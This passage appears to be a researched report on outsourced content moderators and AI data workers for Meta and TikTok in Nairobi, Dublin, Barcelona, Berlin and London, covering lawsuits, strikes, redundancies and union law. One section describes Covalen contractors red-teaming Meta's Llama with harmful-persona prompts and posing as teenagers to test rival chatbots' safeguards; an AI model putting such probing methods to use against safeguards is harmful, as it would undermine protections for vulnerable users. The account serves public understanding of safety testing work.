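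Ongaya concluded that Sama was Meta's agent and that both were employers. Supervision and pay also count under the American joint-employer rule, but Ongaya went further by treating the software as a workplace. By that reasoning, a company that supplies the tools, writes the guidelines and measures the output would run the workplace even if it never met the workers. Many AI companies buy data work this way. Foxglove noted that the same reasoning could apply to TikTok or OpenAI, but warned that the finding still needed confirmation at trial.

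The evidence behind the finding was thin. No witness had faced cross-examination, and the judge had struck out affidavits from Meta and Majorel over formal defects. Sama said its own managers tracked the moderators' work. It also said the Kenyan company had no direct legal relationship with Meta, because its American parent had signed the contract and passed the work down.

Until the trial, the judge's temporary orders barred Sama and Meta from ending the moderators' contracts. They also barred Meta from using Majorel or anyone else for the same work unless it kept the existing moderators, so for that period Meta could not lawfully respond to a dispute by switching suppliers. Both Meta and Sama had to provide proper psychiatric care. Majorel later said the orders had kept it from moderating content and put it under severe financial pressure.

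### Failed talks and unpaid wages

In August 2023 Meta agreed to mediation under Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya. The parties had 21 days to settle, but the talks collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said the companies were "buying time" and kept asking for extensions. Because the talks were confidential, this is only one side's account.

The moderators said they were not being paid, and they asked the court to hold Meta in contempt. Judge Nduma Nderi refused in December, finding that Meta had used lawful means throughout the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023). The June orders had blocked a new supplier without securing the moderators' wages, so the delay hurt them too. Most were foreigners whose permission to stay in Kenya depended on their jobs.

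### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled for the moderators on Meta's objection to being sued in Kenya, and press reports concentrated on that ruling. In its ruling on the June orders the same day, the court set aside Ongaya's decision "in its entirety", including the finding that Meta was the principal employer.

A judge considering temporary orders is supposed to ask whether the claimants have a serious case, whether they would suffer harm that money could not repair and, if the answer is unclear, which side would suffer more from the wrong decision. The appeal judges said Ongaya had instead written what amounted to a final judgment. They did not rule that Meta was not the employer.

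The other judgment, published by Kenya Law, is *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). Meta had argued that it could not be sued in Kenya over these claims because it was foreign, did no business there and employed none of the moderators. The judges said a court could not decide these disputed facts without a full hearing, and dismissed Meta's appeals with costs.

The appeal judges removed the moderators' most valuable finding, that Meta was their "true employer", but let the case against Meta continue, in both instances because the trial court had to hear the evidence first. Some later accounts miss this. Nothias, for example, describes the finding without mentioning its removal. It is no longer a precedent, although the facts behind it could still persuade a trial judge.

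### The cases at the end of 2026

Rulings in both cases were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without giving a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, called the delay "a profound failure". The petitioners considered asking the chief justice to speed up the case.

According to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026), allAfrica reported on 27 April that the labour court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama. The summary mentions no compensation and does not make clear whether the court decided the whole dispute or only a preliminary point. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reported that in November the Oversight Lab, which Mutemi leads, was still calling for compensation, so the April ruling had probably not given the moderators what they asked for.

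The amount the moderators are seeking is uncertain. *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives $1.6 billion, which is more than $8 million each for people who earned about $414 a month. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators sought one million shillings each, about $7,000. Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of a fund for victims in a different lawsuit against Meta, so the figure in the Associated Press report may come from that lawsuit.

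The other lawsuit concerns Facebook's role in the war in Tigray. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued in December 2022, claiming that Meta's algorithms had amplified hateful posts and that the company had moderated them too slowly. One petitioner is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after people attacked him in Facebook posts. The petitioners want the court to make Meta employ enough moderators with the right languages and local knowledge, so the case deals directly with the quality of moderation.

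In April 2025 the High Court allowed the case to proceed, relying on the fact that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners sued, according to Gathimba (2026) in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. Meta was due on 12 November 2026 to argue against adding new evidence. If other courts follow the High Court's reasoning, a local moderation centre exposes a platform to legal risk, and cautious platforms might prefer to review African posts from elsewhere.

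### A union and the law on outsourced work

More than 150 moderators founded the African Content Moderators Union in May 2023 with help from Kenya's Communications Workers' Union, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Richard Mathenge, a co-founder, had spent two years at Sama as an annotator and team leader. His demands in the documentary *Data Workers Organizing* include living wages, transparent pay and recruitment, and training that would let workers move into better jobs. Mathenge wanted one organisation for moderators and other technology workers across Africa. The union has since helped map the chain of contractors between these workers and their clients.

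Kenya's constitution protects the right to form and join a union, as the law firm Oraro's *Legal Analysis of Trade Union Recognition and Collective Bargaining* explains. Under the Labour Relations Act, an employer must recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the employees eligible to join. That rule was little help to the founders from Sama, because the company had already closed its moderation business and the two sides were in court over whether the jobs still existed. The new union does not appear to have signed a collective agreement with Sama, Majorel or Meta.

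A June 2026 judgment strengthened the position of outsourced workers generally. The court held that they may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. It also barred employers from treating them worse than permanent staff, as the head of Kenya's trade union federation explained in Eastleigh Voice's *COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise*.

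The case involved a plantation workers' union. On a plantation, an outsourced worker may do the same job as a permanent employee who has a union contract. Sama's staff worked in Sama's offices, where there was no union contract, and Meta's own employees were in other countries. The ruling would help data workers more if a court decided that Meta's software counts as a workplace, or if a contractor in Nairobi first signed a union contract.

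Another ruling that month requires employers to prove that a job is no longer needed before they make someone redundant, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). For outsourced work, the result may depend on who counts as the employer. Sama could show that it had no moderation work left to offer, while Meta would have had to explain why it was asking Majorel to do the same job.

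On 9 December 2024 Kenya's President announced that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to a petition by 35 technology workers that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes. The petitioners asked a court to stop parliament from considering a bill on outsourcing, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public. They also said the parliamentary majority leader had confirmed that companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless the bill passed.

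Such a law would remove the main pressure that Sama's workers have put on Meta. Kings Korodi of Techworker Community Africa, a Nairobi advocacy group, told Tech Policy Press that officials neglect enforcement because they want to attract outsourcing firms. The government had recently celebrated a $10 million pledge from one such firm, tied to 2,000 jobs. Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side.

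### Intimate footage from smart glasses

Sama continued to annotate data for Meta after its moderation work ended. Some of this data was video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and a voice assistant. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Annotators in Nairobi described what the glasses had recorded so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret similar scenes.

In late February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that the annotators had seen clips of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. Some clips showed bank cards, and annotators could see faces. According to The Next Web, they had no way to flag footage that seemed to have been recorded without consent, and they risked their jobs if they refused to label it.

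In its privacy policy, Meta told users who shared data for AI training that its AI systems would process their footage, but it disclosed little about human reviewers. Bystanders who were filmed had not agreed to anything. The annotators were among the few outsiders who could compare Meta's promises with what it did.

Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of them, identified as Grace. Grace said that Meta emptied the annotators' work queues around midnight on the day the story came out. Managers then began looking for the people who had talked to the journalists, and threatened to "deal with" them.

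On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), and most of the employees worked on the cancelled programme. The Next Web reports that they received six days' notice. Sama said it was following the Employment Act, although the moderators' 2023 case had referred to a statutory notice period of 30 days.

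### Failed standards or retaliation

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards. It did not say which standards or when it had assessed Sama's work. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure beforehand. Both companies have an interest in their own version, and Sama in particular needs other clients to trust its work. But Meta could have supported its claim by publishing an audit or a warning letter, and did not.

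Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers for speaking out and of enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to this accusation. The contract ended within seven weeks of the story, which supports the accusation. Grace also recalled hearing at work that the contract ended because of the Swedish report. That explanation presumably came from Sama's managers, who may have been guessing about Meta's motives. According to Grace and several colleagues, Meta had cited only compliance with Kenyan employment law.

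If Grace remembers correctly, the empty queues are the most informative evidence, because a company that has gradually lost confidence in a supplier does not usually stop the supplier's work at midnight on the day of a newspaper story. But Meta might have stopped the work to protect users while it investigated, and then decided that the programme was no longer worth the trouble. Equidem, a labour rights group, takes a similar view in its statement *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion*, which says that Meta walked away instead of fixing the problems.

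The two explanations may also describe the same decision. If Sama failed to meet a standard of confidentiality, Meta ended the contract because annotators had talked to the press. Sama would be harder to blame for failing to protect the privacy of the people in the videos. Grace said the annotators worked entirely in Meta's software and that Sama only tracked their time. If so, Meta was better placed to blur faces or filter out bedroom footage before the videos reached Nairobi.

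The disclosure very probably led to the end of the contract. It is less certain whether Meta meant to punish anyone, and a court would need Meta's internal messages to find out. Meta's intent made little practical difference to the annotators, because they could expect to lose their jobs either way.

Grace also described a Meta system that recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily output. In 2023, the judge relied on this kind of digital supervision to find that Meta was an employer. If other annotators confirm her account, a future court would have newer evidence of the same arrangement, this time in AI training.

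### What the disclosure achieved

In early March the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, called the report "concerning" and asked Meta how it handled footage from the glasses. On 6 March the Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data protection commissioner to investigate, according to BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*. The commissioner opened an inquiry. Neither regulator had announced a result when the annotators received their redundancy notices in April.

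In the United States, the Clarkson Law Firm brought a class action on behalf of customers, accusing Meta of false advertising for marketing the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned people to think twice before buying or using them.

The disclosure worked well as a way of informing the public. A small number of badly paid annotators revealed a practice that most users could not have discovered. They did it without a recognised union or a safe way to complain inside the company, and journalists abroad gave them an audience that Meta could not ignore.

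It is much less clear that they changed the practice. Meta stopped sending the footage to Sama but could have sent it to another contractor. The people in the videos would then have gained very little, and the new annotators would have known what happened to their predecessors.

Most of the people who lost wages had not spoken to anyone. Grace had worked at Sama for more than ten years and earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. If the other 1,107 workers earned the same, the whole group lost roughly $255,000 a month, a trivial amount for Meta. Sama offered counselling, but Grace did not trust the counsellors because they had lunch with senior managers.

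This also makes the next disclosure less likely. Anonymity can keep a source from being singled out, but the source still loses work if the client cancels the whole contract. An annotator in Nairobi who notices something wrong now has to consider a thousand colleagues' wages as well as their own, and those colleagues have a reason to want the annotator to stay silent. Appen's raters, who criticised Google under their own names, could complain to an American labour agency and were back at work within weeks. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, told Arends that technology companies obey labour law in countries that take it seriously, but that in Kenya "there's nothing to follow".

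In August 2026, a group of 30 workers went back to court to sue over both moderation and AI training with footage from the glasses, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). They want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), an average of 120 million shillings each. One of them, under the codename MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing those who did not comply. The group's claim includes links to a dozen pieces of the material, so a judge can see what non-disclosure agreements had kept from the public.

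## Strikes and redundancies at Meta's contractors in Dublin and Barcelona

Two of Meta's European contractors made large cuts in 2025 and 2026. Telus, a Canadian technology company, dismissed more than 2,000 people in Barcelona on terms it had agreed with the main unions. Covalen put more than 1,100 jobs at risk in Dublin and refused to bargain with a union.

### Moderation and safety testing at Covalen

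Covalen belongs to CPL, a recruitment company owned by the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc. In late 2025, Covalen had about 2,000 staff in Dublin. Some moderated posts on Facebook and Instagram, while others annotated data for Meta's AI.

Part of the annotators' job was to make Meta's Llama models safer. They wrote prompts in the voice of a suicidal person or a paedophile so that Llama would learn not to go along with such requests, according to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*. Workers said this was increasingly distressing and that they had lost some of the break time meant to help them cope. Meta said it required its contractors to offer support such as on-site mental health resources.

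Covalen also ran a project that tested the safeguards of Meta's rivals. Hundreds of contractors posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts.

Meta called this responsible and standard practice, and said it did not train its own models on such comparisons. The three rivals had not agreed to the tests, which their terms of service prohibit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, worried that companies could use safety as a cover for anticompetitive behaviour. The project was still active on 21 April 2026, six days before Covalen announced its largest round of redundancies.

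### From job titles to redundancies

The first strike was about job titles. Around 60 Covalen employees dealt with court orders, carried out investigations and supported the legal team. Covalen classed them as community operations analysts, but they considered themselves paralegals and pointed to grades in CPL's manual that fitted their work better. Ireland's Communications Workers' Union (CWU) wanted a pay review, which it thought should raise their pay by at least €1,000 a year. After months without progress, the employees stopped work for seven hours on 10 December 2025, as The Irish Times' *Workers set to strike at Meta contractor Covalen in dispute over pay* (2025) reported.

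By then a larger dispute had begun. In November Covalen had told about 420 people that their jobs were at risk. More than 310 of them were AI annotators, 59 worked in quality analysis and 51 in management and support. Covalen said from the start that it would pay only the legal minimum in redundancy pay. One employee told The Journal that managers had praised the team's work two weeks earlier.

Members of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) struck on 6 January 2026 and announced further strikes for 15, 16 and 23 January. They wanted union recognition, better redundancy terms, a pay review and more remote work, according to the union's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026). They also still wanted formal recognition of the legal team's role, which the December strike had evidently not settled.

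Cuts to benefits had also helped the union recruit. In *Tech Workers Organise, Unionise, and Strike*, a striker told the left-wing party People Before Profit that losing free food alone cost about €400 a month. Staff used the company's own chat software to discuss such issues without managers, a practice GlobalLogic had banned among its raters a year earlier.

In the end about 300 people lost their jobs instead of 420. The January strikes can't explain much of that difference, because Covalen had already moved 108 people to other roles by the day of the first strike, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies*. Most of the new roles reportedly went to people who had longer service or spoke European languages that were in demand. Recent recruits were therefore less likely to keep a job, and also less likely to qualify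 for a payment if they lost it.

The union accused Covalen of dismissing some workers just before they reached two years' service, when they would have qualified for redundancy pay. Covalen did not discuss individual cases in its public statements. It stressed its redeployment programme and its "direct and meaningful dialogue" with employees.

### Meta's plan and the second round of cuts

In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would therefore rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It promised to use the new systems widely only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still design and check the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to report a user to the police.

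Meta also reported that in early tests, the AI found twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as the human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages.

On 27 April Covalen told staff that another 720 jobs were at risk. Managers blamed "business conditions" and said the decision had nothing to do with performance, according to The Journal. Meta responded by restating its March plan.

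That plan explains only some of the redundancies. It was about moderation, but more than 500 of the 720 jobs were in AI annotation. Most of the jobs in the first round were also in annotation, and Covalen had announced that round four months before Meta published the plan. Meta may have needed fewer annotators as AI took over more of their work.

The union said the redundancies were meant to save money. Ian McArdle, the CWU's deputy general secretary, said Meta was "tearing up vendor contracts" to pay its AI bills. Meta expected to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, largely on AI, and had told its own employees that job cuts would help to offset its investments. Both explanations are plausible, and they are compatible, because a company that wants to save money has a clear reason to cut annotation jobs if AI can do more of the work.

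The union called strikes for 15, 22 and 29 May. On the second strike day, workers protested outside parliament, partly because ministers had treated them differently from Meta's own staff. Meta was cutting about 350 direct employees in Ireland that month, and Enterprise Minister Peter Burke had promised them that "the Government will have your back". According to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*, the CWU said its own requests for help had gone unanswered, although Covalen's cuts were twice as large.

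### Why about 400 workers were due nothing

Irish law entitles a redundant employee to two weeks' pay for each year of service, plus one extra week. The Communications Workers' Union explained that weekly pay above €600 is not counted. Employees with less than two years' service get nothing. About 400 of the 720 workers fell short of two years, 58 of them by only a few weeks, according to The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike*.

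Employers can pay more, and large technology firms in Ireland usually do. Accenture and Genpact, which also do outsourced work, had offered better terms when they cut jobs. Meta's own staff were reportedly due 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. The table applies both formulas to someone on €32,000 a year, the average salary for AI workers at outsourcing firms, according to the union.

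| Length of service | Legal minimum, as Covalen offered | Meta's reported terms for its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Nothing | About €11,100 |
| 2 years | €3,000 | About €12,300 |
| 5 years | €6,600 | About €16,000 |

Workers argued that Covalen and its parent, CPL, could afford to be more generous. If all 720 had earned the average salary, 16 weeks' pay each would have cost about €7 million. CPL made a profit of €26.1 million in 2024, so it could have paid, but the cost would have equalled about a quarter of that profit. The workers also asked how much compensation Covalen receives when Meta reduces a contract. Without such a payment, a contractor has to fund severance just as it loses the income from the work.

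A Meta policy made it harder for Covalen workers to find another job, because people who leave one of Meta's contractors cannot work on Meta projects for another contractor for six months. Some Covalen workers reportedly had job offers withdrawn because of this (The Irish Times, *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform*, 2026). Industry sources replied that such policies are standard and leave people free to work for other clients. The union said many of the available jobs were on Meta projects.

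The policy was especially hard on migrants. Someone on a general employment permit has six months to find a new job, so the ban on Meta work can last for the whole search. The ban also prevents Meta's remaining contractors from quickly hiring people who already know Meta's guidelines.

### What Irish law requires of an employer

Ireland's constitution protects the right to join a union, but an employer can refuse to bargain with it. An employer planning collective redundancies must notify the government and consult employees and their representatives for 30 days, as a minister explained in the Oireachtas (2025), the Irish parliament. Covalen notified the government and consulted representatives the staff had elected, but it did not accept the CWU as the staff's negotiator.

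Those representatives could ask for more money, but Covalen did not have to agree. One striker said that without collective bargaining they could only raise issues and make requests. The representatives and Covalen also disagreed about when the 30 days had begun. Union members said Covalen counted from the video call on 27 April, while the representatives said consultation could not start before they first met management a week later.

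Ireland has public bodies that help settle such disputes. The Workplace Relations Commission brings the two sides together, and if they still can't agree, they can ask the Labour Court to recommend terms. This can be quick, as in another company's redundancy dispute, where the Labour Court held a hearing on 2 June 2026, less than five weeks after consultation began. Covalen's staff said the company consistently refused to take part in either process.

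Even a favourable recommendation might not have got them more money. That spring, the Labour Court recommended that another employer, the manufacturer Castolin Eutectic, pay an extra 1.5 weeks' wages for each year of service. The company declined, and its workers went on strike, according to Conlon (2026) in *SIPTU members at Castolin Eutectic to escalate strike action over redundancy terms*.

By 22 May Covalen was still offering only the legal minimum, although workers estimated that it had offered up to 20 people other roles. The last strike day appears to have been 29 May, when staff protested outside Meta's Dublin headquarters. By early December Covalen appears not to have reached a settlement or recognised the union. RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* reported that the CWU wants the law changed to remove what its general secretary, Seán McDonagh, called the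 employer's "veto" on union representation.

### An agreed package in Barcelona

Telus had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona since 2018 through a local company, CCC Barcelona Digital Services. Its staff reviewed posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese. After Meta ended the contract, Telus dismissed 2,062 people in 2025 under a package that the main unions accepted, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

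These unions' employer was willing to negotiate the terms of the dismissals, which the CWU could not get its employer to do. But Meta had already decided to end the contract, so the unions could make the dismissals less painful but not prevent them.

FIST, a smaller union, rejected the dismissals and took Telus and Meta to court. On 15 September 2026 it asked a Barcelona court to annul the dismissals and reinstate the workers. It called the dismissals retaliation. More than half of the dismissed workers had started legal action over pay because moderators' wages depended on the language they worked in, which they considered discrimination based on language and origin. Some had also sued over the psychological effects of violent content.

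Lawyers for Meta and Telus said the redundancies were made for economic reasons, because the contract that paid for the work had ended. FIST replied that Telus still offered services elsewhere in Europe. That reply is fairly weak, because business in another country does not mean Telus had work for a Catalan or Hebrew moderator in Barcelona. It might show that Telus could have offered some people a transfer.

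It is harder to establish why Meta ended the contract. So many workers had sued that almost any large cut would have affected hundreds of claimants, and their number does not by itself prove retaliation. Meta also reduced its use of contractors elsewhere, including in Nairobi, where it ended its annotation contract with Sama in 2026. But Meta's economic reasons may have included the lawsuits. If the moderators had won equal pay, Telus's costs would have risen and it might have asked Meta for a higher price. To show retaliation, FIST would need evidence that the claims influenced Meta's decision.

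FIST also argued that Meta and Telus were part of one "corporate network". Meta's lawyer called their relationship "purely commercial". As in the American and Kenyan cases, the workers wanted to hold the client responsible as well as the contractor. If only Telus were held responsible, an order to rehire 2,000 moderators would be hard to carry out, since Telus no longer has Meta's posts for them to review. The court did not say when it would rule.

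The main unions' agreement does not show whether Meta retaliated, because a union that expects the jobs to disappear anyway has good reason to accept a package, whatever it thinks of Meta's motives. FIST took a bigger risk in the hope of winning more. It could do so partly because the other unions had already secured something for the workers.

### Whether the strikes interrupted the work

The Dublin strikes were small compared with the redundancies. The CWU had just over 300 members at Covalen in May 2026. If 300 people had stopped work for all seven days that the union announced in January and May, Meta would have lost 2,100 days of work, or about one day's work for the whole Dublin staff. The first round of redundancies removed around 300 people, so Meta lost about as much labour every seven working days.

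The real loss from the strikes was probably smaller. The first January picket lasted only an afternoon and evening, and the union expected a little over 100 people to attend. Nobody appears to have reported a backlog of posts or a delayed safety test.

Most of the strikers also had little leverage, because Covalen had already announced that it needed fewer of them. The 60-person legal team had more. Almost all of its members had joined the union, and some handled court orders that somebody had to answer. Meta's March plan also kept people involved in reports to law enforcement. A longer strike by the legal team might have put more pressure on Meta than a one-day strike by several hundred annotators.

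### Who does the work now

The work has probably gone partly to AI and partly to people elsewhere. The Irish Examiner's *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online* cites a Financial Times report that Meta planned for AI to do 90% of its moderation by the end of 2026. In May, John Bohan of the CWU said quite a lot of jobs remained at agencies that did Meta-related work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that TikTok and Meta had also moved some of the work to lower-cost countries. Meta said it would strengthen its internal workforce, but at the time it was cutting about a fifth of its own Irish staff.

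It is less clear who has taken over the safety testing. Covalen's annotators wrote difficult prompts for Llama and compared rival chatbots, and neither Covalen nor Meta appears to have said whether other people or automated tests replaced them. Meta could have automated much of this work, since AI models can produce hostile prompts in large numbers. The annotators' departure doesn't show that Meta's models became less safe, but Meta lost hundreds of people who had practised finding unsafe answers.

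A former Covalen annotator told the Irish Examiner in September that relying on machines for moderation would not protect children. The annotator had spent 14 months training Meta's AI on this kind of material, but had no figures comparing the AI with human reviewers. The AI performed better than reviewers in Meta's figures, but the examples Meta published mostly involved scams, impersonation and adult solicitation. Meta told the newspaper that people would always help to review the most severe cases, including those involving child safety and suicide.

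The best public evidence on the effects comes from Meta's estimates of how often users see prohibited content. The estimates in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) were mostly steady to the end of 2025, by which time the Barcelona contract had ended. Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.2% of views to about 0.15%, which Meta credited to changes in its detection technology. There was no obvious global decline in moderation, but worldwide averages could easily mask a problem with moderation in Catalan or Hebrew. The figures also stop before Covalen's 2026 redundancies.

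Later figures may be harder to interpret. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Changes in how reviewers label samples can therefore move the estimate even if users see the same posts. Meta plans to use AI for this measurement too in its next reports. If that AI misses the same posts as the AI that removes harmful content, the estimates will stay low while users see more harmful content.

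## TikTok's moderators in Berlin and London

In 2025 TikTok closed most of its moderation operations in Berlin and London. Workers at Google's and Meta's contractors had tried to prove that those companies were responsible for them, but TikTok's moderators did not have to because TikTok employed them directly. The Berlin moderators went on strike, and the London moderators were about to vote on a union. About 550 people lost their jobs, and neither group got a collective agreement.

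### A works council and a union in Berlin

TikTok had about 400 employees in Berlin. It planned to cut 150 from Trust and Safety, the department that moderates posts, and 15 from TikTok Live, whose staff dealt with content producers, according to Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2025). AI and outside contractors would take over the work.

The moderators watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, Zimmermann and Davies reported in *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant*. Sarah Tegge, a moderator, said people could stand the job for three or four years on average. Many of the moderators were not German citizens, and losing the job could affect their right to stay. The moderators had also helped train the AI meant to replace them. One of their slogans, according to the European Federation of Journalists, was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!"

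Two bodies represented these employees, a works council and the union ver.di. Berlin's government described the works council's role in its answers to Wapler's *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok* (2025), a list of questions from a Green member of the city's parliament. When a company plans large cuts, German law provides for two agreements between the employer and the works council:

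1. A reconciliation of interests deals with the cuts themselves: whether they happen, when and how.
2. A social plan deals with the consequences for employees. It can include severance pay, retraining, or a transfer company that employs people for a while as they look for other work.

If the two sides can't agree, either can turn to a conciliation committee, which has members from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee can impose a social plan, but it can't stop the cuts. The employer can go ahead once it has properly tried to reach the first agreement.

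Unlike the works council, ver.di could call a strike, and it could ask for far more than a conciliation committee was likely to award. But German law does not oblige an employer to negotiate with a union. TikTok refused to, and it could keep refusing for as long as it could put up with the strikes. It did talk to the works council, which it had to deal with before it could safely dismiss anyone.

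### The strikes and the social plan

The first strike, on 23 July 2025, lasted one day and included a boat tour on the river Spree. Employees of a social network had never gone on strike in Germany before, according to heise online's *Berlin*.

Ver.di wanted severance pay of three years' salary for each person and a 12-month extension of the notice period. Desmarais, in *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs*, gives the German formula for severance as half a month's pay per year of service. A moderator with four years at TikTok would get two months' pay under that formula and 36 months' pay under ver.di's proposal. The union argued that TikTok was very profitable, that the work was distressing, and that moderators would struggle to use their training elsewhere once AI had replaced them.

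TikTok still had not agreed to negotiate by 23 September, when the moderators, who had already held five one-day strikes, began a four-day strike. They planned a rally for the third day outside the labour court, where TikTok had started proceedings over a conciliation committee.

That committee set the final terms, according to a short Particle.news summary, *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*. About 150 people lost their jobs. Each was to receive at least €17,000, with more for longer service, plus €3,000 per child and €5,000 for a disability. Those who gave up the right to challenge their dismissal in court got a bonus. Some workers whose residence permits depended on the job got a longer notice period. Ver.di ended its campaign without a collective agreement.

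For 150 people, the minimum payments come to about €2.6 million. TikTok said it was investing $2 billion (about €1.7 billion) in trust and safety that year, so it could easily have paid more. Still, even a recent recruit in Berlin received at least €17,000, while Covalen's workers in Dublin with less than two years' service got nothing.

It is unclear how much of this the strikes achieved. The works council could have obtained a social plan without the strikes, and the committee might have awarded the same amount. Like most of Covalen's strikers, the TikTok moderators also had little leverage over a company that already planned to do without them.

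Ver.di also argued on safety grounds that the moderators understood the political and cultural context of German posts, and that TikTok would be more open to manipulation campaigns without them. But a works council's legal rights concern employees and give it no say over user safety. Berlin's government told Wapler that platforms could generally choose who moderated their content. Germany's media regulators think a person should always make the final decision on whether a post is illegal, but no law requires it.

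### A union vote in London

The London moderators were trying to win recognition for United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), part of Britain's Communication Workers Union. The Irish union of almost the same name is a separate organization.

If a British employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The committee decides which workers the union would bargain for (the bargaining unit) and may order a ballot. To win a ballot in 2025, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the votes of at least 40% of the unit, which meant at least 160 votes in a unit of 400. An employer that loses must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. The law does not require it to negotiate over moderation guidelines or the number of videos a person has to review, although the number of videos might have come up in talks about pay at TikTok because bonuses there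 depended partly on speed.

The moderators were due to vote on 29 August 2025. The table shows the main events before and after that date, mostly as described in Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* and *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Internal documents plan for human moderation in London until at least the end of the year |
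| June 2025 | TikTok announces more than 500 new jobs in the UK |
| 22 August 2025 | TikTok tells its London moderators that they face redundancy |
| 29 August 2025 | Planned date of the union vote |
| September 2025 | TikTok creates a team of "AI Data Operations Specialists" |
| 1 December 2025 | TikTok confirms the redundancy of 11 quality analysts |
| December 2025 | Two moderators begin legal action |
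| February 2026 | Four of the quality analysts bring a second claim |

TikTok said the redundancies were part of a global reorganisation, and there is good evidence that one was under way. It had announced the Berlin cuts a month earlier. In October 2024 it had told at least 125 of its roughly 500 British safety staff that their jobs were at risk, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

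Given its global plan, TikTok would probably have cut many of the London jobs eventually. But the plan doesn't explain why TikTok told the moderators about the cuts a week before the vote, when three months earlier it had planned to keep human moderation in London at least until the end of the year. TikTok may have brought the cuts forward because of the union, or it may have happened to finish its plans that week. Internal messages from June to August would probably show which.

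The moderators also had less to gain from the vote than the timing suggests. If UTAW had won recognition, TikTok would have had to consult the union about the redundancies instead of representatives elected by the staff, but the company could still have dismissed the moderators. The union would then have had almost nobody left to represent.

### The two tribunal claims

The two moderators who brought the first claim want their jobs back and compensation for lost pay. British law allows redundancies while workers are organising, but a dismissal because of union activity is automatically unfair, even if the employee had only just joined the company. Tribunals look closely at timing, internal communications and whether the employer's explanation is coherent, according to *Redundancies, AI and unionisation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Collyer Bristow.

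The second claim is about who got the new jobs. The four claimants were quality analysts, who trained outsourced moderators overseas and checked their decisions. In September 2025 TikTok told the analysts to apply for the AI data operations team. Foxglove says the new job was almost identical to their old one except for an "AI element", and that the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools. TikTok rejected every union member who applied, and the 11 analysts left without a job were all in the union.

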